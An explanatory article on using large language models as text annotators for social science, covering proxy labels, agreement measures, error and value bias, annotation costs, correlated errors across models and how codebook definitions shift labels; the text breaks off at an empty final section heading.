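# Language models as data annotators: cost, inherited values and validation against human judgment

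## What it means to let a language model label data

Annotation means giving each item in a collection a label from a fixed set. The items may be social media posts, speeches or a chatbot's replies, and the labels may be "hateful" and "not hateful", or "left-wing" and "right-wing". Social scientists annotate texts to count and compare them. AI developers do it to train their systems and to check how those systems behave. For a long time, the labels came from trained research assistants or from crowd workers, who do small online jobs for small fees on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. When a collection was too large to label by hand, researchers often trained a classifier, a statistical program simpler than a language model, to imitate a batch of human labels.

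Large language models seem to make much of that labour unnecessary. A model predicts how a text will continue, so if the text is a post and an instruction to choose a label, the most likely continuation is usually a label. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) caution in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the most likely continuation need not be the correct one. A model used this way is an *annotator model*. Its label is a *proxy label* when it replaces a human label that a study would otherwise collect.

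The practice dates from about 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and crowd workers 6,183 tweets and news articles to label, with the same instructions as their research assistants. Measured against the assistants' labels, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. The model they tested, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, but the recommendation to use models as annotators caught on. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested models as annotators or gave advice on using them, and 85 favoured the practice, at least under certain conditions. Adoption has been slower in the most prestigious journals. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in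 social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers published between 2022 and late 2025 and found 27 that prompted a model to measure a social concept, none of them from 2022. Most of the 27, though, used the model's output in their main analysis.

### From a post to a row of data

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) prints a prompt containing a tweet whose writer boasts of having just got an apartment in downtown Columbus and calls the reader "bitch". Whether the tweet counts as hate speech depends on the *codebook*, the written definitions and rules that annotators have to apply. One codebook definition, reproduced in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), covers language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that aims to humiliate or insult its members, on the basis of attributes such as race, religion or gender. An accompanying note excludes profanity that isn't aimed at an identity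 group. By that rule the tweet is offensive but not hateful. An annotator might still object that the word demeans women, and a thorough codebook would cover that case too.

The researcher next turns the codebook into a *prompt*, the text that goes to the model. The task, the definitions and the permitted labels usually stay the same from prompt to prompt, and only the post changes. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* has the model reply in short codes, so the right reply to the apartment tweet is "OL, NH", meaning offensive language but no hate speech. Gilardi and colleagues opened a new chat session for every tweet so that earlier labels could not influence later ones.

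A language model replies in text, which may contain more than the label. When Fang and colleagues asked a model to score from 0 to 2 how specific a student's study goal was, it wrote a short essay with the score at the end. Software then has to find the label, a step known as parsing. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) converts the reply to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for a match in the list of permitted labels. If the model has reasoned first, the parser reads only the last line, and if it finds no valid label there, it takes the last one in the whole reply. A fallback of this kind could turn "this is not hate speech" into the label "hate speech". Many systems now offer structured output, which forces the reply into preset fields and avoids most of these errors.

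Sometimes the model gives no label because it refuses or a content filter blocks the post. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded such items and another that repeated the request until the model returned a number. If hateful posts trigger the filter more often than harmless ones, discarding them makes the collection look more civil than it is.

Finally, the label goes into a dataset, in a row with the post's identifier, its date and any other data the study records. The labels then look like any other column. The model, prompt, settings and output rules that produced them make up the *configuration* of the run, and a different configuration might have produced different labels.

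### From an idea to a labelling rule

Unlike a post's length, its hatefulness is a *construct*, a concept that researchers can observe only through indicators. Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) gave political scientists a standard four-level account of how to get from such a concept to data. The first level is the background concept, which for hate speech includes everything people mean by the phrase, from racial slurs to incitement to any cruel remark. A study turns this into a systematized concept, usually an explicit definition. The third level is indicators, which are any systematic procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) restates the scheme with "annotation procedures" as the third level, and treats problems of validity as slippage between levels. The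 third level consists of the codebook and training in it for human annotators, and of the whole configuration for an annotator model.

On this account, a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier deliberately set aside disputes about the background concept. A critic who finds the definition above too narrow, because it doesn't cover personal abuse, can still ask whether a set of labels follows it. The *conceptual fidelity* of labels is how closely they follow the study's own definition.

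The correct label can depend on the definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compare four codebooks for "protest" and consider a sentence about angry youths smashing the windows of businesses. The sentence describes a protest under a codebook that includes riots, but not under one that excludes violence by the protesters. Researchers who don't write down their definition cannot tell a mistaken label from a difference in meaning. Of the 135 hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 23 report no definition, 41 come with their own and 71 adopt an earlier one.

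Labels can also be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the rule were to mark every post that contains a swear word as hateful. Any two annotators would agree on nearly every post, and both would mark the apartment tweet as hateful every time. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) say that mechanical rules such as counting keywords are easy to repeat but tend to miss the concept being measured, while rules that leave room for judgment come closer to the concept but produce more disagreement.

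Annotator models are prone to repeating the same mistakes because they label so consistently. In the study by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time on average, and 97% with the randomness turned down, while two trained assistants agreed with each other 79% of the time. Yet ChatGPT matched the assistants on only 59% of tweets from 2023 when it had to label each one as being about content moderation or not. It kept misclassifying tweets about the suspension of particular users.

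Fang and colleagues give a smaller example in which the cause is easier to see. The model's score for goal specificity was one point higher than the expert's in seven of ten student conversations and matched it in the other three. The model's explanation of one score described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable". The prompt had named specificity without defining it, and the model was also giving credit for being measurable and actionable.

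### Error rates and agreement

To measure this, researchers compare the model's labels with a *human reference sample*, a set of items that people have labelled. The definitions treat these human labels as correct, although that assumption is disputed.

The *miss rate* is the share of items truly in a category that the annotator leaves out of it. If 100 posts are hateful and the annotator marks 80 of them, the miss rate is 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of items truly outside the category that the annotator puts in it. *Prevalence* is the share of the whole collection that belongs to the category. With true prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the prevalence that a study will measure is

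measured prevalence = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term counts the hateful posts that the annotator catches, and the second counts the harmless ones it adds.

Kotte tested three small open models on 500 tweets, 43% of them hateful according to the reference labels. Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60.4% of the others, so its estimate of prevalence was 75.2%. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Its estimate of prevalence was 43.0%, the same as the reference figure, because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. Anyone who checked only the total would have trusted Zephyr's labels, and would then have gone wrong on any question about which users or which months were hateful. These models have seven billion parameters each and are well behind current ones, so their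 error rates are no guide to what a researcher would get today, but errors can cancel in this way with any annotator.

Plain accuracy hides as much when a category is rare. If one post in ten is hateful, an annotator that never marks anything is 90% accurate. *Chance-corrected agreement* deals with this by asking how far two annotators agree beyond what guessing at their usual rates would give. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts:

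| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so raw agreement is 90%. Now let each of them mark 10% of posts as hateful at random. Both would say "hateful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "not hateful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

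κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The low kappa is fair because, if A's labels are the reference, B has missed half of the hateful posts, which a reader couldn't tell from "90% agreement".

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. Here it is about 0.45. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. Neither measure tests whether the labels are correct, so two annotators who share a mistaken idea of hate speech can score close to 1.

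### Slips, misunderstandings and value bias

A wrong label can come about in at least three ways, and the difference matters because the remedies differ.

The simplest error is a random slip. The model labels the apartment tweet correctly on most runs, but on one run the sampling happens to produce "hate speech". People also slip when they are tired or click the wrong box.

A misunderstanding occurs when the annotator uses a different definition from the study's. A model that labels all profanity as hate speech has misunderstood the codebook above. The researcher may be at fault. Halterman and Keith distinguish errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying a complete one. They also note that a human annotator tends to ask about an unclear rule, whereas a model returns a plausible label and the gap goes unnoticed. Better instructions can reduce misunderstandings. After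 Fang and colleagues revised their prompt in response to such errors, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.89.

*Value bias* is systematic labelling error that results from a moral, political or policy stance the model has acquired. A model can acquire such a stance during *post-training*, the stage after initial training on text, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves. For example, suppose a codebook treats all religions alike, and two posts are identical except that one insults a religious minority and the other a religious majority. A model that labels only the first as hateful may be applying a view about who needs protection, even if it has the codebook's definition.

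Telling value bias from misunderstanding is hard. Mistral's 60% false alarm rate may mean that post-training made the model over-cautious, which is roughly Kotte's interpretation. But the task instruction named the two labels without defining them, so the model may have been using a broader definition of hate speech. Kotte does not claim to have isolated the cause, because the three models differ in several ways.

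Only random errors average out. If a model labels a post correctly nine times in ten and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five less than 1%. A model that mistakes profanity for hate speech will give the same wrong answer on all five runs, and on every other post with a swear word in it. Value bias repeats in the same way. The average error over *N* labels is *b* plus the average of the random errors, where *b* is the bias the labels share. When random errors are as likely to push up as down, their average shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√*N*, but *b* stays the same.

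That condition about slips is stricter than it looks. If 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and an annotator flips 5% of labels at random, it will miss 5 hateful posts and wrongly label 45 harmless ones as hateful, because there are many more harmless posts. It will therefore report 140 hateful posts. A larger collection would leave the estimate at 14%, but labelling each post several times would bring it down towards the true 10%.

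The choice of prompt and model also affects every label at once. The usual margins of error account for the sampling of items but not for this choice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that as the number of items grows, the margins narrow but the error from the choice of prompt and model does not shrink, so nominal 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often.

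Polling several different models helps less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they would have chosen the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but they did so substantially more often, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Answering exam questions is different from annotation, but a misreading of "hateful" shared by several models would survive a vote for the same reason.

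## What the labels cost and what the saving leaves out

Researchers put up with errors like these because human labels are expensive. Suppose a team wants three people to decide whether each of 100,000 posts is hateful, and each decision takes 30 seconds. The work takes 2,500 hours, which costs $37,500 in wages at $15 an hour. Crowd-work platforms also charge a fee. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired people to look for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, and paid the platform a fee equal to a third of the wages. The same rate would raise the total here to $50,000.

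Some of the labels will also be useless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" meant one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers kept only some workers' answers but had to pay everyone, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

### The model's bill

Commercial developers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Each call to the model includes the whole codebook and one post. If the codebook is 1,000 tokens long (about 750 words), each post 50 and each reply 10, then 100,000 calls use 105 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the calls cost 105 × $0.10 + 1 × $0.50 = $11. OpenAI was charging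 the same rates in September for its smallest GPT-6 model, Luna.

A longer codebook, a stronger model or step-by-step reasoning increases the cost. The table assumes 500 reasoning tokens per post, which developers bill as output.

| 100,000 posts | Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 in, $0.50 out) | Sonnet 5.5 ($2 in, $10 out) | Fable 5.2 ($8 in, $40 out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token codebook, label only | $11 | $220 | $880 |
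| 1,000-token codebook, reasoning | $36 | $720 | $2,880 |
| 10,000-token codebook, label only | $101 | $2,020 | $8,080 |
| 10,000-token codebook, reasoning | $126 | $2,520 | $10,080 |

Discounts can greatly reduce these costs. Both companies halve the price for batches of requests that can wait. They also charge less for rereading recently stored text, which for Fable 5.2 lowers the price from $8 to $0.20 per million tokens. If every call uses the stored codebook, the $8,080 in the table falls to about $280, so there is little reason to shorten the definitions to save money.

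The cost of reasoning is harder to reduce, and reasoning may not improve the labels much. Hakimi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 25,974 comments with and without reasoning. The run with reasoning took 26 hours of GPU time, compared with 2.5 hours for the run without it. Agreement with the human labels was 80.3% with reasoning and 78.9% without.

Estimates of annotation costs go out of date quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), and by September the GPT-6 version cost half the reduced price per input token. Using an expensive model and many tokens per example can still remove most of the saving. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) allows about 10,000 tokens per example and estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive model,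 costs about $0.36 per example, compared with £0.41 for three crowd workers. A model run on the researchers' own machines would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

### The costs that remain

Someone still has to write the codebook, and the first draft is seldom good enough. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024), research assistants label a sample separately, discuss their disagreements and label it again. They repeat this until they agree well enough on their first attempt at a fresh sample, and then write down the rules. Across six tasks, models matched the human labels better with these codebooks than with codebooks written in one go, by 0.1 to 0.5 points of kappa. Part of that gain arises because the human labels also followed the revised codebook.

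Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten crowd workers whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and the workers agreed only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.175). The team then split the question into whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2's agreement with people rose from 77.3% to 84.4% when its prompt was split the same way, although the wording of the definition also changed. Running the model on all 25,974 comments cost $28, not counting any of this work.

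The human reference sample is the next expense. Cheng and colleagues use 120 to 200 items. Having three people label 200 posts takes five hours and costs $75, but if 5% of posts are hateful, the sample will contain only about ten hateful ones. A model that misses two of the ten could have a true miss rate between about 3% and 56%. The team would need to label about 2,000 randomly sampled posts to find 100 hateful ones. That would cost $750, more than labeling the whole collection with Sonnet.

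Having people check the model's labels instead of labeling from scratch may save money, but the resulting reference sample would probably make the model look better than it is. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that people were less likely to correct a suggested label when flagging an error meant supplying the right value.

Running the model repeatedly multiplies its cost. A team can limit this by comparing prompts and models only on the reference sample. Cheng and colleagues also tried using two more models only for items the first model was unsure about. In at least one of their tasks, the extra models did not help, as one would expect if they repeated the first model's mistakes.

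The developer may also withdraw the model. A team that labels next year's posts with a new model has to validate it on the reference sample. The team should probably relabel the old posts too, since otherwise a jump in hate speech between the two years could come from the change of model. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, does not avoid the problem. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and customers will lose their fine-tuned models when the company retires the base models they were built on.

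Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping an open-weight model as a backup, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Wherever a closed model did best, they found an open one whose accuracy was not detectably different. With samples of this size, though, a test could easily fail to detect a gap of five percentage points.

Most of these costs don't depend on the number of posts. With a reference sample of 2,000 posts and Sonnet at $220, the team saves about $36,500 on a collection of 100,000. On a collection of 2,000 it saves nothing, because people have already labelled every post.

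### What the cheap labels deliver

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to label 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 US election. The models received definitions of conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, and answered true or false for each. For a random sample of 1,000 posts, 34 crowd workers did the same task, with three workers per post, and the majority answer became the human label.

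Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $8.97 depending on the model, and about $130 for a single crowd worker. At those rates, all six models together would cost about $1,140 for the full collection and three workers per post about $38,000. The agreement figures, in Cohen's kappa, are less comfortable:

| Category | Between models (average) | Between workers (average) | Each model with the workers' majority |
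|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 | unclear |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | unclear |

(For sensationalism and satire, the published figures in the last column are identical for all six models, presumably through a copying error.)

Wang and colleagues take the high agreement among models as a sign of reliable labelling, though the models agree with one another more than with people. This may be because the models share an understanding of "hate speech" that the workers don't have, or because the workers' majority label is too noisy for any annotator to match well. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, allows that agreement among several models could come from either a correct label or a shared bias.

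An expert's labels can help decide between the two, and Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels. In that project, at least, the expert agreed more often with the crowd majority (88.3% of comments) than with Qwen3.5 (75.8%). In 26 of the expert's 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not.

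In the election study, the share of posts labeled as speculation also depended heavily on the model, ranging from 32.8% to 58.6% across six models given the same posts and definition. The most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed least with the workers on conspiracy and hate speech. Majority votes of three models missed, on average, 15% of the posts that the workers called speculation and 51% of those they called satire. All six models are out of date, so current ones may do better, but the low agreement among the workers would remain.

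Both the models and the human annotators caused problems. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro during the study, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no answer on hate speech for about 4% of posts. Many of the early human workers marked everything true or everything false until the team tightened its entry requirements.

The TikTok project got closer to its human labels. On 5,000 comments that people had also labelled, GPT-5.2 classed 28.1% as anti-immigrant, compared with 22.8% for people. Most classifiers trained on the larger set of model labels beat those trained on the smaller human set. But on border control, all four combinations of model and prompt exceeded the human rate by 45 to 63 percentage points. These figures are imprecise because the topic had few comments and the workers often disagreed on how to label them. Still, because the error appeared with both models and both prompts, a team could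 not have found it by comparing their outputs.

### Reasons other than money

Some researchers would use a model even if it cost as much as human annotators, partly to spare people disturbing material. Hakimi and colleagues give this as a motive, citing evidence of psychological harm from sustained exposure to hostile content. People still have to read the reference sample, but that involves much less reading. With three people per post, labelling all 100,000 posts takes 300,000 readings, while a sample of 2,000 takes 6,000.

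Models also save time. In the election study, five of the six models took between one and just over three minutes to label 1,000 posts, and the sixth took half an hour. One crowd worker would need almost eight hours. The practical gap is smaller because many workers can label at once. The crowd studies in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* each finished within two days, while student annotators took several weeks. Speed is most useful early on, when a team can revise a definition and see the new labels within hours.

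Privacy depends on where the model runs. A team that uses a commercial service sends its posts or interview transcripts to another company. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more to process data within a chosen region, but the data still goes to them. Running an open model on the team's own computers keeps the text away from both outside companies and crowd workers. In the TikTok project that option was affordable, since renting equivalent hardware for Qwen3.5 would have cost about $73 with reasoning and $7 without. However, Qwen3.5 agreed with people less often than GPT-5.2 did, on 80.3% of the comments in the reference sample compared with 84.4%.

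### Money saved against fidelity lost

In the worked example, human labels cost 37.5 cents a post and Sonnet's cost about 0.2 cents. Whether the cheaper labels are the better buy depends on their errors. Suppose that 10% of the posts are truly hateful, and that the model misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The estimated prevalence will be 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. With 100,000 posts, the usual 95% margin of error is only 0.2 points either way, so the team would report a range of 12.3% to 12.7%, which excludes the true figure of 10%.

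For $375, three people could label a random 1,000 posts. If their majority labels are correct, their estimate will typically fall within 1.9 points of the true 10%. Running the model on a million posts would cost $2,200 and narrow its margin of error to less than a tenth of a point, but its estimate would still center on the same wrong figure. The model labels every post with the same configuration, so labeling more posts doesn't change its error rates.

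The model's labels can still be useful for tracking change over time. A set of 1,000 human labels spread over two years comes to about 42 a month, too few to show a trend, while the model provides more than 4,000 a month. If the model's error rates stay the same from month to month, a rise in its count reflects a real rise. The number of human labels that a large set of model labels is worth therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

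Buying labels from several models is the obvious remedy, and a poor one if their errors coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot replies, and measured the average correlation ρ between their errors. They then calculated how many independent judges would give an equally steady average error rate:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

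The errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Mixing developers made little difference among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, where the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's own models. Earlier evidence had suggested that it should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors among models from the same company. The effective number indicates how little new information another similar model adds, though it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding two more judges as alike as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5,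 at similar prices, would raise the bill by two-thirds but the effective number only from 1.4 to 1.5. The effective number could never exceed 1.8, however many such judges the team added.

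## Whose definition the model applies

Different models may make the same mistakes because they learned similar meanings for a word like "toxic". Their training text contains many uses of the word, moderation policies, and arguments about what counts as toxic, and post-training adds examples that people have rated. A model already associates the label with certain kinds of text before a researcher supplies a codebook.

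*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this" in an online game. Someone studying disruptive players might count the message as toxic, though a hate-speech codebook would exclude it. On most posts, which are easier, the codebook's definition and the model's prior one lead to the same label. A correct label on an easy post can't show which definition the model applied, so researchers have to set up cases where the two would lead to different labels.

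### How closely the model's idea fits the codebook

The team's main study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used nine models and five datasets of social media posts, game chat, news comments and forum comments. The datasets define their categories very differently. One covers only attacks on identity groups, another any profanity, and a third any rude comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

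The researchers asked each model to explain the concept, with questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then measured how close the answer came to the dataset's own definition, and called the result *definition-specific familiarity*. The measurement relies on a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the model's answer and **d** the list for the dataset's definition, familiarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

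familiarity = (**a** · **d**) / (|**a**| |**d**|).

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Encoders differ, so the researchers averaged the results from six.

The researchers added a sixth dataset for this test, making 54 pairs of model and dataset. Familiarity had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, but much of that arose because some datasets are easier than others. After they removed the average differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62. On the same dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. This correlation accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17).

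A model could also succeed because it has memorised the texts. To check, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a text and measured how well it reproduced the rest. Models that reproduced the texts better were no more accurate on the same dataset.

These results do not prove that a better understanding of the concept causes better labels, because the calculation accounts for differences between datasets but not between models. A generally more capable model might both write better definitions and label more accurately. A team could still run the check before choosing a model, without any human labels.

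### What a better prompt repairs

In the same study, the codebook only partly corrected a poor fit. Each model labelled 1,000 texts per dataset using only the category name, then labelled them again with definitions, examples or both. Adding the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the alternative prompts, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors.

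That last figure is hard to interpret because it appears to pool prompts containing the right definition with prompts containing another dataset's. A follow-up with six of the models used only material from the right dataset. For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers took 100 initial errors and gave the model some labelled examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of the errors. But the models could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat themselves. Some of the remaining "errors" may also be mistakes in the human labels, in which case the model should not have changed its answer.

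The models also rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. Prompting corrected 51.8% of the errors made with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90.

When the researchers deliberately supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models' labels changed accordingly. A narrow definition of hate speech made the share of texts assigned to the category about 12 percentage points too low, and a broad definition of gaming toxicity made it about 13 points too high. On the news comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which wrong definition the models received. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, compared with 87% when the models had no definition at all. Because confidence reflects only how well a text fits the definition in the prompt, researchers can't use it to detect that a project is using the wrong codebook.

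A model that is easy to steer can also be led into errors more easily. With the narrow hate-speech definition, Mistral-Small corrected 73.7% of its initial errors on the other datasets but made 21.0% of its correct labels wrong. Nearly four in five labels were initially correct, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Swapping the definitions

A harsher test leaves every definition intact but attaches it to the wrong label. If a researcher swaps the headings of a codebook's entries for "rally" and "march", anyone who follows the codebook exactly must label a march as a "rally".

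In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three codebooks covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the policies in party platforms. They paired each codebook's labels with the wrong definitions in ten different ways, and had the small open model Mistral-7B label 1,000 documents each time.

| Codebook | Label follows the shuffled definitions | Label stays as in the original | Some other label, or none |
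|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party platforms | 3% | 30% | 67% |

The model rarely followed the shuffled definitions. With two of the codebooks, though, most of its labels matched neither the shuffled definitions nor the original ones, so the contradiction seems to have made the labelling break down. In a smaller test, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the shuffled definitions for about a quarter of the documents on protests and political violence, and for none of the party platforms.

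*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when definitions were swapped, and concludes that models rely heavily on the definitions. But performance would also drop if the swap merely confused the model.

Fine-tuning on human labels improved the models' accuracy under the ordinary codebooks. When the definitions were shuffled, fine-tuning raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points across six combinations of model and codebook. Agreement with the shuffled definitions rose reliably in only one of the six, by 2 points. A fine-tuned model can therefore reproduce a team's past labels more accurately without getting better at applying the team's written rules.

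Labelled examples in the prompt had far more influence than definitions. Mishra and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a category's items the annotator finds with how many of its labels for that category are right. With fully shuffled definitions, Mistral's F1 was below 0.03 when the examples followed the original pairing of labels and definitions, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the shuffle. A team that revises its codebook but leaves the old examples in the prompt may keep getting labels based on the old rules.

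### Moving a boundary and renaming a category

Models followed even the wrong definitions in one study and mostly failed to follow them in the other, but the two studies set different tasks. Casanova and colleagues kept the same label but changed which comments it covered. A model that labels "toxic" comments under a hate-speech definition has to leave out ordinary insults, but people would still call the remaining comments toxic. Mishra and colleagues changed the names of categories without changing what they covered, so a model had to write "rally" for something the prompt described as a march. They note that their audit doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category.

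The models in the toxicity study may also have followed the definitions even though their accuracy stayed fairly stable, because only posts near a boundary could change label. A threat containing a racial slur is hateful, offensive and toxic under all the definitions, and a remark about the weather is none of these. Together, the experiments suggest that a definition can shift the boundary of a familiar category much more easily than it can give a familiar word a new meaning.

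*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a scheme for coding political events in which announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest, and ending one after negotiations is "yielding", a form of cooperation. Full guidance, including rules and examples for such cases, raised average F1 across four small open models to 0.63, from 0.46 with category names alone. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing any rule, changed 21.2% of the labels.

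Replacing category names with neutral codes such as "category 7" may help keep a word's ordinary meaning out of the labels, but it also removes useful information. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) hid the category names in the codebook on political violence, and Llama's F1 for the category "other" fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Hiding the names in a second codebook made little difference.

### Changing a rule and rewording it

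Labels can also change just because the new definition is worded differently. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the two effects. Three more recent models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, and under paraphrases that kept a definition's rules. *Definition sensitivity* is the share of texts whose label differs between two competing definitions, averaged over all the pairs. The baseline is the share whose label differs between two wordings of the same definition. The table gives the range across the three models.

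| Concept | Labels that change with the definition | Labels that change with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

For every concept and model, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a new wording did. Individual cases suggest that the models were applying the rules in the definitions. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models labeled it a protest under a definition that requires three participants but not under one that requires fifty, and they included the number in their explanations.

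The figures at both ends of the range are misleading. The 61% for fake news comes from Sonnet, which received up to 50 texts at a time and often gave a whole batch the same label. The texts were single sentences and lacked the facts about the news outlet that some definitions require. Hate speech labels appear to depend little on the definition mainly because the sample contained so little hate speech. Sonnet labeled about 4 of the 600 texts hateful under one definition and about 20 under another, so estimates of how common hate speech is could differ fivefold depending on the definition.

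Even a modest revision to a definition can change how a model labels texts. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes and their pickets between its 2021 and 2024 codebooks. With the newer rules, Gemma's share of texts labelled as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3%. Sonnet's fell only from 72.0% to 70.3%, although it switched 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way. Other texts that moved from "indeterminate" to "include" offset most of that difference.

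Some of the baseline variation comes from the model's inconsistency. When Mamaev and colleagues repeated identical prompts on a few batches, 12.2% of Sonnet's assassination labels changed, about as many as changed under a paraphrase. They chose the protest and assassination texts to include borderline cases, so labels in a typical collection would probably change less. They compared the models only with themselves, so their results show that definitions affect the labels but not whether the labels are correct.

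### When the codebook leaves something out

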